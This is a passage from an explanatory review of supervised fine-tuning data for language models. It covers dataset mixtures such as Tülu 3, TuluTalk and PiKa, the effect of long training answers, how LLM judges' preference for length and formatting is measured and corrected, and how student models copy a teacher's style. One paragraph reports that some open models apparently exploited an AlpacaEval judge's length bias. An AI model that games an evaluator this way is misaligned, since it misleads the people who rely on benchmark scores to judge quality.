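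SFT often also prepares a model for reinforcement learning, which can reward only what the model already does some of the time. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), SFT establishes how the model responds, and reinforcement learning then improves individual subjects such as maths. Turing LLM's SFT uses 5.27 million examples, 53% of them with reasoning, but its reinforcement learning uses only about 76,000 prompts in four specialist areas.

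SFT contributes more to some finished models than to others. Olmo 3 Think 7B scored 69.6% on AIME 2024 after SFT and 71.6% at the end of training. The Instruct version, which answers without long reasoning, rose from 6.7% to 44.3% over the same period. A developer who judged the Instruct data by the score after SFT would have badly underestimated the final model.

### Adding and removing sources

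Ai2 tested the case for breadth while designing Dolci Instruct. Its researchers tuned an OLMo 2 model on a base of 100,000 examples, then added up to 100,000 from one category at a time:

| Training data | GSM8K (maths) | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval (chat) | IFEval (instructions) | Average of eight tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 30.1 | 23.2 | 5.8 | 61.7 | 29.0 |
| Base + maths | 39.7 | 18.3 | 5.4 | 54.0 | 29.3 |
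| Base + code | 28.2 | 26.8 | 5.8 | 57.3 | 28.7 |
| Base + precise instructions | 42.2 | 14.6 | 5.5 | 74.1 | 30.7 |
| Base + WildChat | 32.2 | 23.2 | 19.2 | 59.7 | 30.9 |

Each addition changed both the size and the content of the dataset, but different additions raised scores on different tests, so the kind of data clearly mattered. Most additions lowered some other score. Adding maths examples, for instance, lowered the IFEval score by almost eight points. A developer who adds data for one skill may therefore need more data for the others to make up the loss.

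Ai2 found that nearly every source helped on at least one test, so it included at least part of each in the final mixture. Under this rule, mixtures grow with the number of skills tested. The rule is also lenient, because with eight tests a useless source would probably raise at least one score by chance.

The researchers also removed sources from the finished Tülu 3 mixture. Without its maths data, the GSM8K score fell from 76.2 to 64.1, and without WildChat, the AlpacaEval score fell from 12.4 to 7.5. Each of the four removals lowered the overall average by 1.2 to 2.1 points. Five runs on the full mixture with different random seeds varied by only 0.3 points, so these losses are probably not due to chance.

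Removing a group of synthetic datasets caused the largest single drop, cutting the IFEval score from 72.8 to 53.6. Only about 30,000 examples in that group, or 3% of the whole mixture, teach precise instruction following. Ai2 wrote them to cover the same 25 types of constraint that IFEval tests, such as a required number of paragraphs. A small amount of closely matched data can evidently have a large effect on a benchmark score, but users will often give other types of instructions.

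Ai2 tested the effect of dataset size more directly by training on smaller samples of the Tülu 3 mixture with the same proportions. The average score kept rising up to the full mixture, with large gains on GSM8K, though TruthfulQA scores fell. Ai2 stopped at 939,344 examples because it had reserved its other prompts for preference tuning. These results are better evidence for large datasets than their popularity is, though training on the larger samples probably also took more updates.

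Olmo 3's Think model got worse when its developers gave it more SFT on reasoning traces from Qwen3 32B, a strong reasoning model. By then it seems to have gained most of what it could from imitation. The same kind of trace was useful in preference tuning, where the developers paired it with a worse answer.

### TuluTalk

Djuhera and colleagues tried to build a smaller and better mixture from Tülu 3 and SmolTalk. They first had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct label almost every example in both sets for its type of task, the clarity of its prompt and several other properties. For this they used Magpie, a framework for labelling and generating training data, which they extended to handle whole conversations.

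For examples with a single exchange, a reward model (a model trained to predict which answers people prefer) scored the answer. It also scored a reference model's answer to the same prompt. The grade is the difference:

$$\Delta r = r^{*} - r_{\mathrm{base}}$$

Here $r^{*}$ is the score of the dataset's answer and $r_{\mathrm{base}}$ is the score of the reference answer. A positive grade means the dataset's answer scored higher. For longer conversations, the Llama judge graded the whole exchange from 0 to 5.

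The labels showed that Tülu 3 and SmolTalk are similar in size and quality but differ in content. The judge rated more than 80% of the prompts in each set good or excellent. In Tülu 3, 95% of examples have a single exchange, while 70% of SmolTalk's have several. Maths makes up 36% of Tülu 3 and 23% of SmolTalk, which has far more editing, creative writing and advice.

The researchers developed their selection rule on samples of about 100,000 examples from each set. They first selected for quality alone, keeping conversations with an excellent prompt and a grade of 5, and single exchanges with an excellent prompt and a grade above the median. This left about 80,000 examples. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 48.33 over 14 benchmarks after training on them, compared with 48.07 for the Tülu 3 sample and 48.88 for the SmolTalk sample. The filter removed many requests for information, which made up 12% of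 the remaining examples, compared with 25% in Tülu 3 and 20% in SmolTalk.

They then identified the task types that had shrunk most and restored some examples of those types, accepting slightly lower grades. This added only 3,000 examples and raised the average to 48.55, still below the average for the unfiltered SmolTalk sample.

Applied to the full sets, the rule kept 808,000 examples, 14% fewer than Tülu 3 and 23% fewer than SmolTalk. The researchers called the result TuluTalk and compared it with both on five base models:

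| Base model | Tülu 3 | SmolTalk | TuluTalk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.32 | 51.38 | 51.62 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 47.68 | 47.85 | 48.34 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48.67 | 47.61 | 48.94 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 35.16 | 35.49 | 35.89 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 32.45 | 31.92 | 32.68 |

TuluTalk led the better of the other two sets by 0.23 to 0.49 points. Any one of these leads could be noise, since Ai2's runs varied by 0.3 points on a different group of tests. But if the three sets were equally good, a set chosen in advance would have only a 1 in 243 chance of coming first on all five models, so TuluTalk's advantage is probably real, though very small.

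It is less clear that quality caused the advantage. The comparison doesn't include a random sample of 808,000 examples from the two sets combined, so part of the advantage could come from mixing them. Mixing isn't enough by itself, since Llama-3.1-8B averaged 50.74 when trained on both full sets (1.98 million examples), lower than when trained on SmolTalk alone. The 14 benchmarks also don't test safety, the focus of 12% of Tülu 3's examples. A mixture that dropped all of those examples might score higher but produce a worse assistant.

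In Djuhera and colleagues' experiments, quantity had a bigger effect than quality, although they conclude that high-quality examples, rather than sheer quantity, drive large gains. On Llama-3.1-8B, going from the 100,000-example samples to the full sets raised the average by 2.3 points for Tülu 3 and 2.5 for SmolTalk, about ten times TuluTalk's lead over SmolTalk. Training on the smaller TuluTalk took 38 GPU-hours, compared with 45 for Tülu 3. But having a 70-billion-parameter model read nearly two million examples must have taken far more computing power than the seven GPU-hours saved.

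Some quality filters also apply to only part of the data. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), on Portuguese models, describes an SFT mixture of about 874 million tokens. Its developers required a high quality score in every category except general instruction following, which makes up 80% of the tokens.

### PiKa's 30,000 examples

In *PiKa*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025) make the best recent case for a small general dataset. They gave GPT-4o descriptions of experts in fields such as medicine and law, and had it write a difficult request to suit each one. It then wrote several answers to each request, and a reward model picked the best. The resulting 30,000 answers average about 1,300 tokens, roughly twice as long as LIMA's.

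Yin and colleagues tuned the Llama-3-8B base model on this set and compared it with Meta's official assistant, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They report that Meta used more than 10 million examples, along with preference tuning. The AlpacaEval figures include a correction for answer length, and the Arena-Hard figures do not:

| Training data | Examples | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K | Average of six benchmarks |
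| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PiKa | 30,000 | 32.8 | 33.5 | 52.8 | 63.5 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 1 million | 12.4 | 7.7 | 67.0 | 67.1 |
| Meta's official recipe | over 10 million | 28.4 | 24.5 | 71.7 | 67.4 |

The PiKa model beat the official model on both chat tests but scored almost four points lower on average on the six benchmarks with fixed answers. About four fifths of that gap comes from GSM8K, which is unsurprising because the PiKa set has no maths or coding data. GPT-4o was both the teacher and the main judge on the chat tests, so it might favour answers like its own. PiKa also came out ahead on AlpacaEval after the length correction when GPT-5 and GPT-4.1-mini were the judges, but both are OpenAI models too.

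More of the same data added little: a PiKa model trained on 10,000 examples scored 31.0 on AlpacaEval 2, close to the 32.8 for the full set. The kind of request mattered more, since training on 10,000 easier requests lowered the score to 21.9. Yin and colleagues attribute this drop to difficulty, but difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because a model trained on a set written without the expert descriptions scored only 13.8, even though GPT-4o rated that set slightly harder than the easy one.

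## Whether long training answers are better or only look better

Models trained on LIMA and PiKa, two small datasets with unusually long answers, did well in preference tests. A model may learn more from long answers, or judges may prefer the long answers it then writes. To separate these explanations, researchers have selected training examples by length alone and checked whether the resulting models still win when length can't help them.

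### The longest thousand answers in Alpaca

In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tuned Llama-2-7B on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers. On 1,030 prompts from five test sets, with GPT-4 as the judge, this model beat one trained on LIMA 46.3% of the time, lost 28.3% of the time and tied on the rest. It also beat a model trained on all of Alpaca and one trained on the 1,000 examples that ChatGPT had graded highest. Results were similar with PaLM-2, a Google model, as the judge.

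ChatGPT had graded most of the longest examples at about 3.5 out of 5, well below the 4.5 that AlpaGasus required. Either the examples were useful in a way these grades didn't measure, or GPT-4 was favoring the trained model's answers for something other than quality.

The win over LIMA is less secure than the headline suggests. Zhao and colleagues also tested three base models on MT-Bench and on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. Lengths are apparently in characters:

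| Base model | Training data | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Average length | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | All of Alpaca | 2.74 | 586 | 3.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | LIMA | 2.74 | 1,360 | 3.95 |
| Llama-2-7B | Longest 1,000 | 3.16 | 1,810 | 3.96 |
| Mistral-7B | All of Alpaca | 3.42 | 450 | 5.35 |
| Mistral-7B | LIMA | 6.76 | 1,197 | 6.18 |
| Mistral-7B | Longest 1,000 | 7.13 | 937 | 5.80 |
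| Llama-2-13B | All of Alpaca | 3.90 | 556 | 5.40 |
| Llama-2-13B | LIMA | 5.64 | 1,097 | 5.18 |
| Llama-2-13B | Longest 1,000 | 4.80 | 1,104 | 5.32 |

On AlpacaEval 2, training on the longest examples beat training on LIMA with two base models and lost with the third. Both wins were by about 0.4 points, or roughly three answers out of 805. LIMA did better on benchmarks with fixed answers, where it raised Llama-2-7B's average from 53.1% to 55.9%, while the longest examples added only about a point. The longest examples beat the full Alpaca set more consistently, at least on AlpacaEval 2.

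### Three checks for judge bias

Zhao and colleagues consider it settled that judges' preference for longer answers doesn't explain their results. They rely mainly on three checks, some much stronger than others.

On the 1,030 prompts, the length-selected model and the LIMA model wrote answers of similar average length, so length is unlikely to explain most of the 46-to-28 result. On AlpacaEval 2, however, the length-selected 7B model wrote a third more than the LIMA model. The comparison also doesn't rule out length as the reason for the win over the full Alpaca set, because the model trained on that set writes far shorter answers.

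For that comparison, they made the models trained on all of Alpaca and on the ChatGPT-graded examples write more by blocking the end-of-turn token until after the 150th token. This brought the average lengths close together, and both judges still preferred the length-selected model. The evidence is weak, because a model that has finished its answer and can't stop will mostly add filler. The result shows that adding filler wasn't enough to change the judges' preference, but not how they would rate a naturally long answer.

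A version with Mistral-7B is more convincing. The researchers asked the full-Alpaca model to write a set number of paragraphs, which brought its answers to an average of 197 tokens, compared with 184 for the length-selected model. They also asked the length-selected model to use as few words as possible and compared it with a lengthened version of the model trained on ChatGPT-graded examples. The length-selected model won both comparisons, so it had evidently learned something besides writing more, though a model trained on terse answers may simply be bad at writing longer ones on request.

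In the third check, a human comparison, people preferred the length-selected model to the full-Alpaca model in 71.0% of 425 judgments, a margin too large for chance to explain. The researchers had told the raters to disregard length, but people may not be able to do that. The result supports the claim that the longest Alpaca examples are better than Alpaca as a whole. It doesn't show whether they are better than LIMA, because the raters never saw LIMA's answers.

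Zhao and colleagues also doubled the maximum output to 4,096 tokens for their best 7B model. Its average answer grew from 1,801 to 2,478 characters, but its win rate barely changed (7.88 to 7.83). This result is less informative than it looks because an answer of 1,801 characters is far below the old limit, so the extra text must come from a minority of answers that ran on without stopping.

The other result is stronger. ChatGPT criticised and rewrote the 1,000 longest answers, and training Llama-2-7B on the new versions raised the win rate from 3.16 to 6.00, although the model's answers became slightly shorter. The gain therefore came from something other than length, but not necessarily from greater accuracy, since the rewriting prompt suggested adding bullet points and adjusting the level of detail.

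### Longest, shortest and random examples

Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested the same rule on three pools and included a random control. The pools were Alpaca, Dolly and WizardLM, a set of 70,000 synthetic examples. GPT-4 scored each pair of answers twice, in both orders, and an answer won only if it scored higher both times. The table gives the wins of the longest-answer model minus its losses, as a percentage of all prompts:

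| Pool | Longest examples used | Against the whole pool | Against random choice | Against ChatGPT's grades | Against a varied choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca | 1,000 | +45 | +46 | +41 | +53 |
| WizardLM | 4,200 | +19 | +14 | +6 | +15 |
| Dolly | 1,000 | +14 | +28 | +29 | +20 |

Models trained on the shortest examples did very badly against the whole pools, with margins of −79 to −85.

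The advantage of length was much smaller in WizardLM. In a first attempt, a model trained on only the 1,000 longest WizardLM examples did worse than one trained on the whole pool. WizardLM's answers seem to be longer than Alpaca's, since in Zhao and colleagues' experiments a model trained on all of WizardLM wrote 45% more than one trained on all of Alpaca. Selecting WizardLM examples by ChatGPT's grades also worked slightly better than selecting them by length (a win rate of 4.32 against 4.09), and the resulting model wrote 38% less. Selecting for length may therefore help mainly by removing very short answers, with little further benefit once answers are reasonably full.

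Shen also checked whether GPT-4 was rewarding length itself. In a sample of 50 wins over the full-Alpaca model, four of the winning answers were worse and had won only because they were more detailed. Shen takes this 8% error rate as evidence that GPT-4 is reliable enough. But in another 33 cases, both answers met the request about equally well and GPT-4 chose the more detailed one, so two thirds of the sampled wins depend on whether the reader wanted more detail. Shen agreed that the detail made those answers more helpful, but this was the judgment of the person whose method was being tested, made while reading GPT-4's explanations.

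Shen then removed "level of details" from the grading criteria and told GPT-4 not to let length influence it. The new verdicts matched the old ones 94.17% of the time. This could mean that GPT-4 had no length bias, or that it had one and the instruction didn't remove it.

Better evidence comes from tests without a judge. On seven benchmarks with fixed answers, the model trained on the longest Alpaca examples averaged 49.9, compared with 47.9 for random examples, 46.2 for all of Alpaca and 47.4 for the untuned base model. More than 40% of the lead over random examples comes from BBH, where training on random examples lowered the base model's score but training on the longest ones didn't. Each figure seems to come from one run. Still, writing more can't raise a model's score on multiple-choice questions, so at least some of the benefit is probably real.

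It is less clear that length causes the improvement. About 70% of the instructions with the longest Alpaca answers use the verbs "write", "generate", "create" or "compose", so selecting for length also selects open-ended writing tasks, much as IFD does. Also, 1,000 long answers contain far more text than 1,000 random ones, so models trained on them have more to learn from.

### Equal numbers of tokens

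A fairer comparison would hold the amount of text constant. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano did this in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning* (October 2026). They scored every example on four measures: total length, the rarity of the answer's words, the similarity in meaning between prompt and answer, and the response ratio, which is answer tokens divided by prompt tokens. For each measure, they sorted the examples by score and split them into three groups with about the same total number of prompt and answer tokens. Training a separate model on each group, with two base models, two datasets (Flan and Natural Instructions) and four measures, took 48 runs.

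The response ratio was the most consistent predictor. Models trained on the third with the highest ratios were best at predicting held-out answers. Similarity between prompt and answer also looked useful in Natural Instructions, but in Flan the middle third by similarity did best. Necula and colleagues traced this to the fact that the middle third contained almost half of the Flan examples with the highest response ratios. When they removed those examples and sorted the rest again, the middle third lost its advantage. Removing the examples with the highest similarity barely changed the results for response ratio.

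High-ratio examples can be short. In Flan, 85.5% of them are in the shortest third by total length. Their median prompt is 44 tokens and their median answer is 24.5, compared with 113.5 and 3 for the rest of Flan. In Natural Instructions, the median high-ratio answer is 9 tokens. The experiment mostly compares answers of a sentence or two with answers of a single word or label, so it provides little evidence on whether a 300-word answer is better than a 100-word one.

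Holding the total constant also doesn't equalise what the models learn from. If the medians are typical, answers make up about 36% of the tokens in the high-ratio third of Flan and under 3% in the rest. Since most of the learning signal comes from the answers, the high-ratio models had perhaps 14 times as much text to learn from. Necula and colleagues interpret their result similarly, as showing the value of "answer-dense supervision". This is a good reason to prefer examples with short prompts when training on a fixed budget, but a weaker reason to lengthen the answers, because padding would raise the ratio too.

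The judge scores were less clear. Claude Sonnet 5 graded answers to 100 held-out prompts, and the confidence intervals for the thirds overlapped heavily, although the high-ratio models scored near the top in all four pairings of model and dataset. The study used only one random seed and a tenth of each dataset, and trained with LoRA instead of updating the whole model. Necula and colleagues warn that filtering by response ratio could discard correct, useful short answers, and they advise against using any single measure as a universal filter.

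### How researchers measure a judge's bias towards length

Longer answers often contain more information, so a judge's preference for them isn't necessarily a bias. Researchers therefore construct pairs of answers in which they control whether the extra length adds information.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) used two kinds of pair. For 50 questions, a model expanded a short answer with elaboration but no new facts, on average from 64 words to 178. An unbiased judge should call these pairs ties. For another 25 questions, Soumik cut a full answer of about 485 words down to about 182, so the longer version really was more complete and should win. The bias score is the share of the first kind of pair in which the judge chose the longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the shorter. It runs from −1 to +1, and zero means no preference. The judges are models from 2024 and 2025:

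| Judge | Bias score on padded pairs | Chose the complete answer on cut pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

All five models could recognise a more complete answer, but Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro also clearly favoured padding. The test used only 50 pairs, so the scores for GPT-4o and Claude are consistent with no bias in either direction. The prompt also affects the scores. GPT-4o's rose to +0.26 when Soumik asked it to reason step by step first.

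Formatting had a larger effect than length. On 30 pairs of answers with the same content, four of the five judges chose the version with markdown headings and bullet points over plain prose 73% to 97% of the time. Two human readers chose it 57% of the time, though two people are a small sample. The judges' preference matters for the Alpaca experiments because the rewritten answers that nearly doubled the win rate probably had more of this formatting.

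Judges' response to padding has since changed. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, padded one answer in each of 500 pairs and compared the verdicts before and after. Padding made GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, more likely to prefer an answer, but it made five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, less likely to. When the researchers padded the better answer, all five chose the other one often enough to count as biased, which here means wrong verdicts on more than 5 prompts in 100 beyond chance, even though the prompt told them to ignore length. Whether this is a bias is debatable, because the better answer's main advantage was clarity, which padding may have removed.

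Padding tests use artificial answers, and judges may treat ordinary long answers differently. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 LLM judges with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of ordinary model answers in seven languages. On average, the judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time and people chose it 60.2% of the time. For overall quality, judges and people chose the longer answer almost equally often when the two answers were similar in length, but when one was at least twice as long, the judges chose it 9.1 points more often than people. Most of these judges are older than those Lukassen and colleagues tested, so newer models may be closer to people. The 60.2% may be the more important figure, because it means that people also tend to choose longer answers, whether for their content or their length.

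Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that judges mostly reward the amount of information in an answer. When they tripled the length of GPT-4's answers by repeating the same text, which added no information, the win rate against the single version fell below 50%. Asking for detailed answers raised the win rate, and asking for concise ones lowered it. Their explanation fits GPT-4 as a judge, but Soumik's results show that some judges have also rewarded longer answers that add no new facts.

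### Length-controlled win rates

If a benchmark can't avoid a biased judge, it can try to subtract the bias. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what the win rate would have been if both models' answers had been equally long. They fit this formula to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{win}) = \mathrm{logistic}\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\frac{\Delta}{\sigma} + \psi\gamma_x\right)$$

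The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The term $\theta$ is the model's general advantage over the baseline model, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of prompt $x$, and $\psi$ is the weight of that difficulty for this model. In the middle term, $\Delta$ is how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those differences, and $\phi$ is the strength of the length effect. The tanh function flattens out, so extra length counts for less and less. If a model wins more often on the prompts where its answers are longer, its fitted $\phi$ is positive.

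Suppose a model has $\theta = -0.4$ and $\phi = 1$, all its answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and prompt difficulty has no effect. Since $\tanh 1$ is about 0.76, its raw win rate is $\mathrm{logistic}(-0.4 + 0.76)$, or 59%. Dubois and colleagues control for length by setting the middle term to zero, which leaves $\mathrm{logistic}(-0.4)$, or 40%. The model appeared to beat the baseline, but it is estimated to lose at equal length.

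The correction makes scores much harder to inflate. Dubois and colleagues asked one version of GPT-4 for concise, normal and detailed answers. Its raw win rate against its own normal answers was 22.9% for concise answers, 50% for normal ones and 64.3% for detailed ones. With the correction, the figures were 41.9%, 50% and 51.6%. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance.

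But a concise answer can lose because it leaves out something useful, and the correction removes part of that loss too. Hu and colleagues had people compare GPT-4's answers under different prompts with its normal ones:

| GPT-4's answers | People's win rate | Judge's raw win rate | Judge's length-controlled win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |

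The raw win rates are closer to people's choices in both rows. Hu and colleagues conclude that the correction is unreliable. A fairer reading is that the correction estimates which answers people would prefer if lengths were equal, while the people in this test compared answers of different lengths and may have been influenced by length themselves.

Hu and colleagues prefer to compare each answer with a reference answer of about the same length. With lengths matched this way, people chose the detailed answers 56.0% of the time, and the judge chose them 55.4% of the time. About half of the detailed answers' lead among people remained. Length alone can't explain this remaining lead, though it could still come from style.

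### What survives, and how length got into the datasets

The case for training on fuller answers is strongest when the alternative is very short ones. Training on only the long examples in Alpaca gave better results than training on the whole dataset, both in human comparisons where outputs were roughly equal in length and on Shen's fixed-answer benchmarks. A full answer gives a model more text to learn from than a few words do, and is often a better example of the task. The case for going from full answers to very long ones is much weaker. LIMA's training answers are more than twice as long as the longest in Alpaca, yet neither set is consistently better. In WizardLM, selecting examples by length worked little better than selecting them by ChatGPT's grades. Harada and colleagues found only a modest relation between a dataset's average length and benchmark gains.

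Win rates alone don't show how much of an improvement is real. The model trained on GSM8K solved three times as many problems as the one trained on LIMA, but won almost no comparisons. Many developers still used such win rates to choose their data, which would tend to favour datasets with long answers.

Even a small preference for longer answers raises the average length of the answers chosen. Suppose a teacher writes two answers to every prompt, one of 200 words and one of 300. Choosing between them at random gives an average of 250 words. If people choose, and pick the longer answer as often as Mikhailov and colleagues' annotators did, the average is 260. At the LLM judges' rate, it is 265. Two thirds of that increase would remain if the judges preferred longer answers only as often as people do. Reward models, which developers often use to choose between answers, can have similar preferences.

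Some evidence suggests that this happened to released models. When Dubois and colleagues corrected the AlpacaEval leaderboard in 2024, the largest falls in rank were among open models that had gone through preference tuning, while one version of GPT-4 with short answers rose 20 places. They note that this is consistent with open models having exploited the judge's bias. It doesn't show that anyone did so deliberately, or how much of the effect came from SFT data rather than later training. But the graders that developers relied on in 2023 included ChatGPT, and an early version of it rewarded padding in Lukassen and colleagues' test. The datasets chosen in those years kept their long answers after the judges improved.

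## How chat-style synthetic answers teach length

A student model learns the length of its teacher's answers the same way it learns their content, because it is trained to predict every token in an answer. Experiments with several kinds of teacher support this, though the effect depends heavily on the teacher and on which prompts have long answers.

### Matching the teacher's stopping points

A student trains on its teacher's answers with the ordinary SFT loss, as *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) describes. Suppose that at some point in an answer the teacher writes token $v$ next with probability $q(v)$, and the student gives that token probability $p(v)$. The average loss at that point is

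$$-\sum_v q(v) \log p(v)$$

This is lowest when $p(v) = q(v)$ for every token. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) describes the goal of SFT as aligning the model's output distribution with the data's.

The end-of-turn token is one of the tokens in the sum. Suppose 100 training answers reach a point that looks the same to the student, and five of them end there. The choice between stopping and continuing then adds an average loss of 0.20 if the student stops with a probability of 5%. The loss is 0.24 if that probability is 1%, and 0.29 if it is 20%. Leaving differences in wording aside, let $s_k$ be the probability of stopping at position $k$. The chance that an answer has exactly $n$ tokens is

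$$s_n \prod_{k<n} (1 - s_k)$$

A student that matches the teacher's stopping probability at every position will therefore also match how often the teacher writes answers of each length.

The same argument applies to the teacher's other habits. If 60% of the training answers open with "Great question!", the loss is lowest when the student opens 60% of its answers that way. If the student is then run with settings that always choose the most likely token, it will open every answer that way.

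One habit can also lead to another. Suppose every training answer restates the question, lists five points and ends with an offer of more help. The student model's output may contain everything useful by token 40, but no training answer stops there, so the model minimizes its loss by learning to continue through the list and the offer before emitting the end-of-turn token.

A student would also copy long answers written by people, but chat models probably make these habits easier to learn because their answers are so uniform. Feuer and Hegde (2025) found in *WILDCHAT-50M* that even models from different developers gave unusually similar answers to the same prompts. In practice, training stops before reaching the lowest possible loss, so the argument is better at predicting whether a student's answers will get longer or shorter than at predicting their exact length.

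### A dataset with 80% long answers

Suppose 80% of the answers in a dataset have 400 tokens and 20% have 40. In every 100 answers, the long ones contain 32,000 tokens and the short ones 800. The training code can weight all tokens equally, or it can average the loss within each answer first, so that every example has equal weight. The two kinds of answer then have these shares of the total weight:

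| Part of the answer | Weighting | Long answers | Short answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole answer | Tokens equal | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Whole answer | Examples equal | 80% | 20% |
| First token only | Tokens equal | 80% | 20% |
| First token only | Examples equal | 29% | 71% |

The last row may be surprising. When the code averages within each answer, the first token has a weight of 1/400 in a long answer and 1/40 in a short one. So the 80 long answers contribute 80/400, or 0.2, and the 20 short ones contribute 20/40, or 0.5.

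The first token can commit the student to one kind of answer. Suppose the long answers all begin with "Great" and the short ones with "Yes", and the prompts give no clue about which will follow. With equal token weights, the student would learn to write a long answer 80% of the time. Long answers still supply 97.6% of the training signal, so the student is trained far more on lists and summaries than on short replies. Weighting examples equally would reduce the share of long answers to 29% in this case, even though it sounds neutral.

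In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained models to write very long texts. Averaging the loss by example led to worse results on long tasks, so they weighted all tokens equally.

### Prompts with short answers

In most datasets, the prompt gives a clue to the length of the answer. Every probability in the loss depends on the prompt, so the best length can differ between kinds of prompt. If all the yes-or-no questions have 40-token answers, the loss on such questions is lowest when the student stops after about 40 tokens, however many essays the dataset contains. The weighting then doesn't change the best solution, though it may affect how quickly training approaches it.

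A student model learns to be long-winded only if its training data includes long answers to questions that deserve short ones, such as a teacher model's 120-word answer to "Can I freeze cooked rice?" A high average answer length isn't enough by itself.

Training can also make answers shorter. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026), further tuning with LoRA reduced a small Llama chat model's average answer to trivia questions from 7.07 tokens to 4.66. Giving the original model examples of short answers in the prompt reduced the average only to 5.89. Because the answers were already very short, these results don't show how easily a wordy assistant would learn brevity.

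Bai and colleagues provide better evidence that students learn length separately for different prompts. They trained one model on 180,000 ordinary chat examples and another on the same examples plus 6,000 answers of 2,000 to 32,000 words. They asked both models for texts of a stated length and scored how close each text came to it. A text of the right length scores 100, and the score falls to zero at four times the requested length or a third of it. A model asked for 500 words would score 67 for writing 1,000 and 50 for writing 250.

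On requests for under 500 words, the model trained with the additional long answers scored 83.9 and the other scored 83.8. On requests for 500 to 2,000 words, they scored 75.6 and 77.8, respectively. Adding at least 12 million words of long text therefore had little effect on scores for short answers. However, every test prompt stated a length, so the experiment doesn't show how the additional text would affect answers to questions that don't specify one.

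### Early imitations of ChatGPT

The best-known test of style transfer is from 2023. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tuned LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations and answers, most of which users had shared online. They then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts. A second ChatGPT answer to each prompt gives a rough upper limit on how similar the two could be:

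| Measure | LLaMA, untuned | 20 million tokens | 150 million tokens | ChatGPT's second answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses a list where ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Adds a summary paragraph where ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with ChatGPT's answer length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

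The students learned the tone almost at once, and their use of lists kept getting closer to ChatGPT's. The correlation shows that they also learned which prompts ChatGPT answers at length, as the argument about prompts predicts. It doesn't show that their answers were as long as ChatGPT's, since the correlation would be the same if every answer were half as long.

Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 7B model's score fell from 17 to 10 and the 13B model's from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that the students had copied ChatGPT's style without its accuracy.

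The size of the fall is hard to interpret because the test, like SQuAD, requires an exact match, so wordy answers lose points even when they are correct. The paper mentions a tension between conversational training data and such benchmarks. Still, the student models didn't improve on MMLU or coding problems either, which supports the paper's conclusion that accuracy hadn't transferred.

They also trained models on 6,000 synthetic question-and-answer pairs in the style of Natural Questions, after asking ChatGPT to keep the answers to a few words. Scores rose to 22 for the 7B model and 27 for the 13B model. Part of this gain may also come from the format, but the experiment shows that ChatGPT can supply short answers if the developer asks for them.

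*A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* suggests how copied length could make answers less accurate. Across its datasets, longer training answers went with longer outputs, and a student model that has learned to write at length may lack the knowledge to do so accurately. When asked what Kevlar is made of, a Llama-2-7B model trained on LIMA's long answers correctly described it as a synthetic fibre, but then listed supposed uses, including concrete, asphalt and stockings, and repeated the list over and over. LIMA's answers are mostly human-written, so this problem isn't limited to synthetic data.

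### The same prompts with different teachers

A fairer test of a teacher's influence keeps the prompts fixed and changes only which model answers them. Feuer and Hegde collected replies from 54 models to more than a million conversations each, using real users' messages from WildChat. They then used six of these models as teachers, training Llama-3.1-8B on 250,000 conversations from each. The students' length-corrected AlpacaEval scores ranged from 13.4 to 41.0, while their scores on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, ranged only from 46 to 49. The choice of teacher evidently had a large effect on chat performance and a small one on reasoning.

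The researchers also counted formatting in 80 answers from each of two teachers and their students:

| Model | Bold passages | Third-level headings | Bulleted lists | Length relative to teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-72B (teacher) | 741 | 135 | 230 | |
| Its student | 808 | 149 | 260 | 1.01 |
| Llama-3.3-70B (teacher) | 406 | 22 | 116 | |
| Its student | 331 | 32 | 109 | 0.97 |

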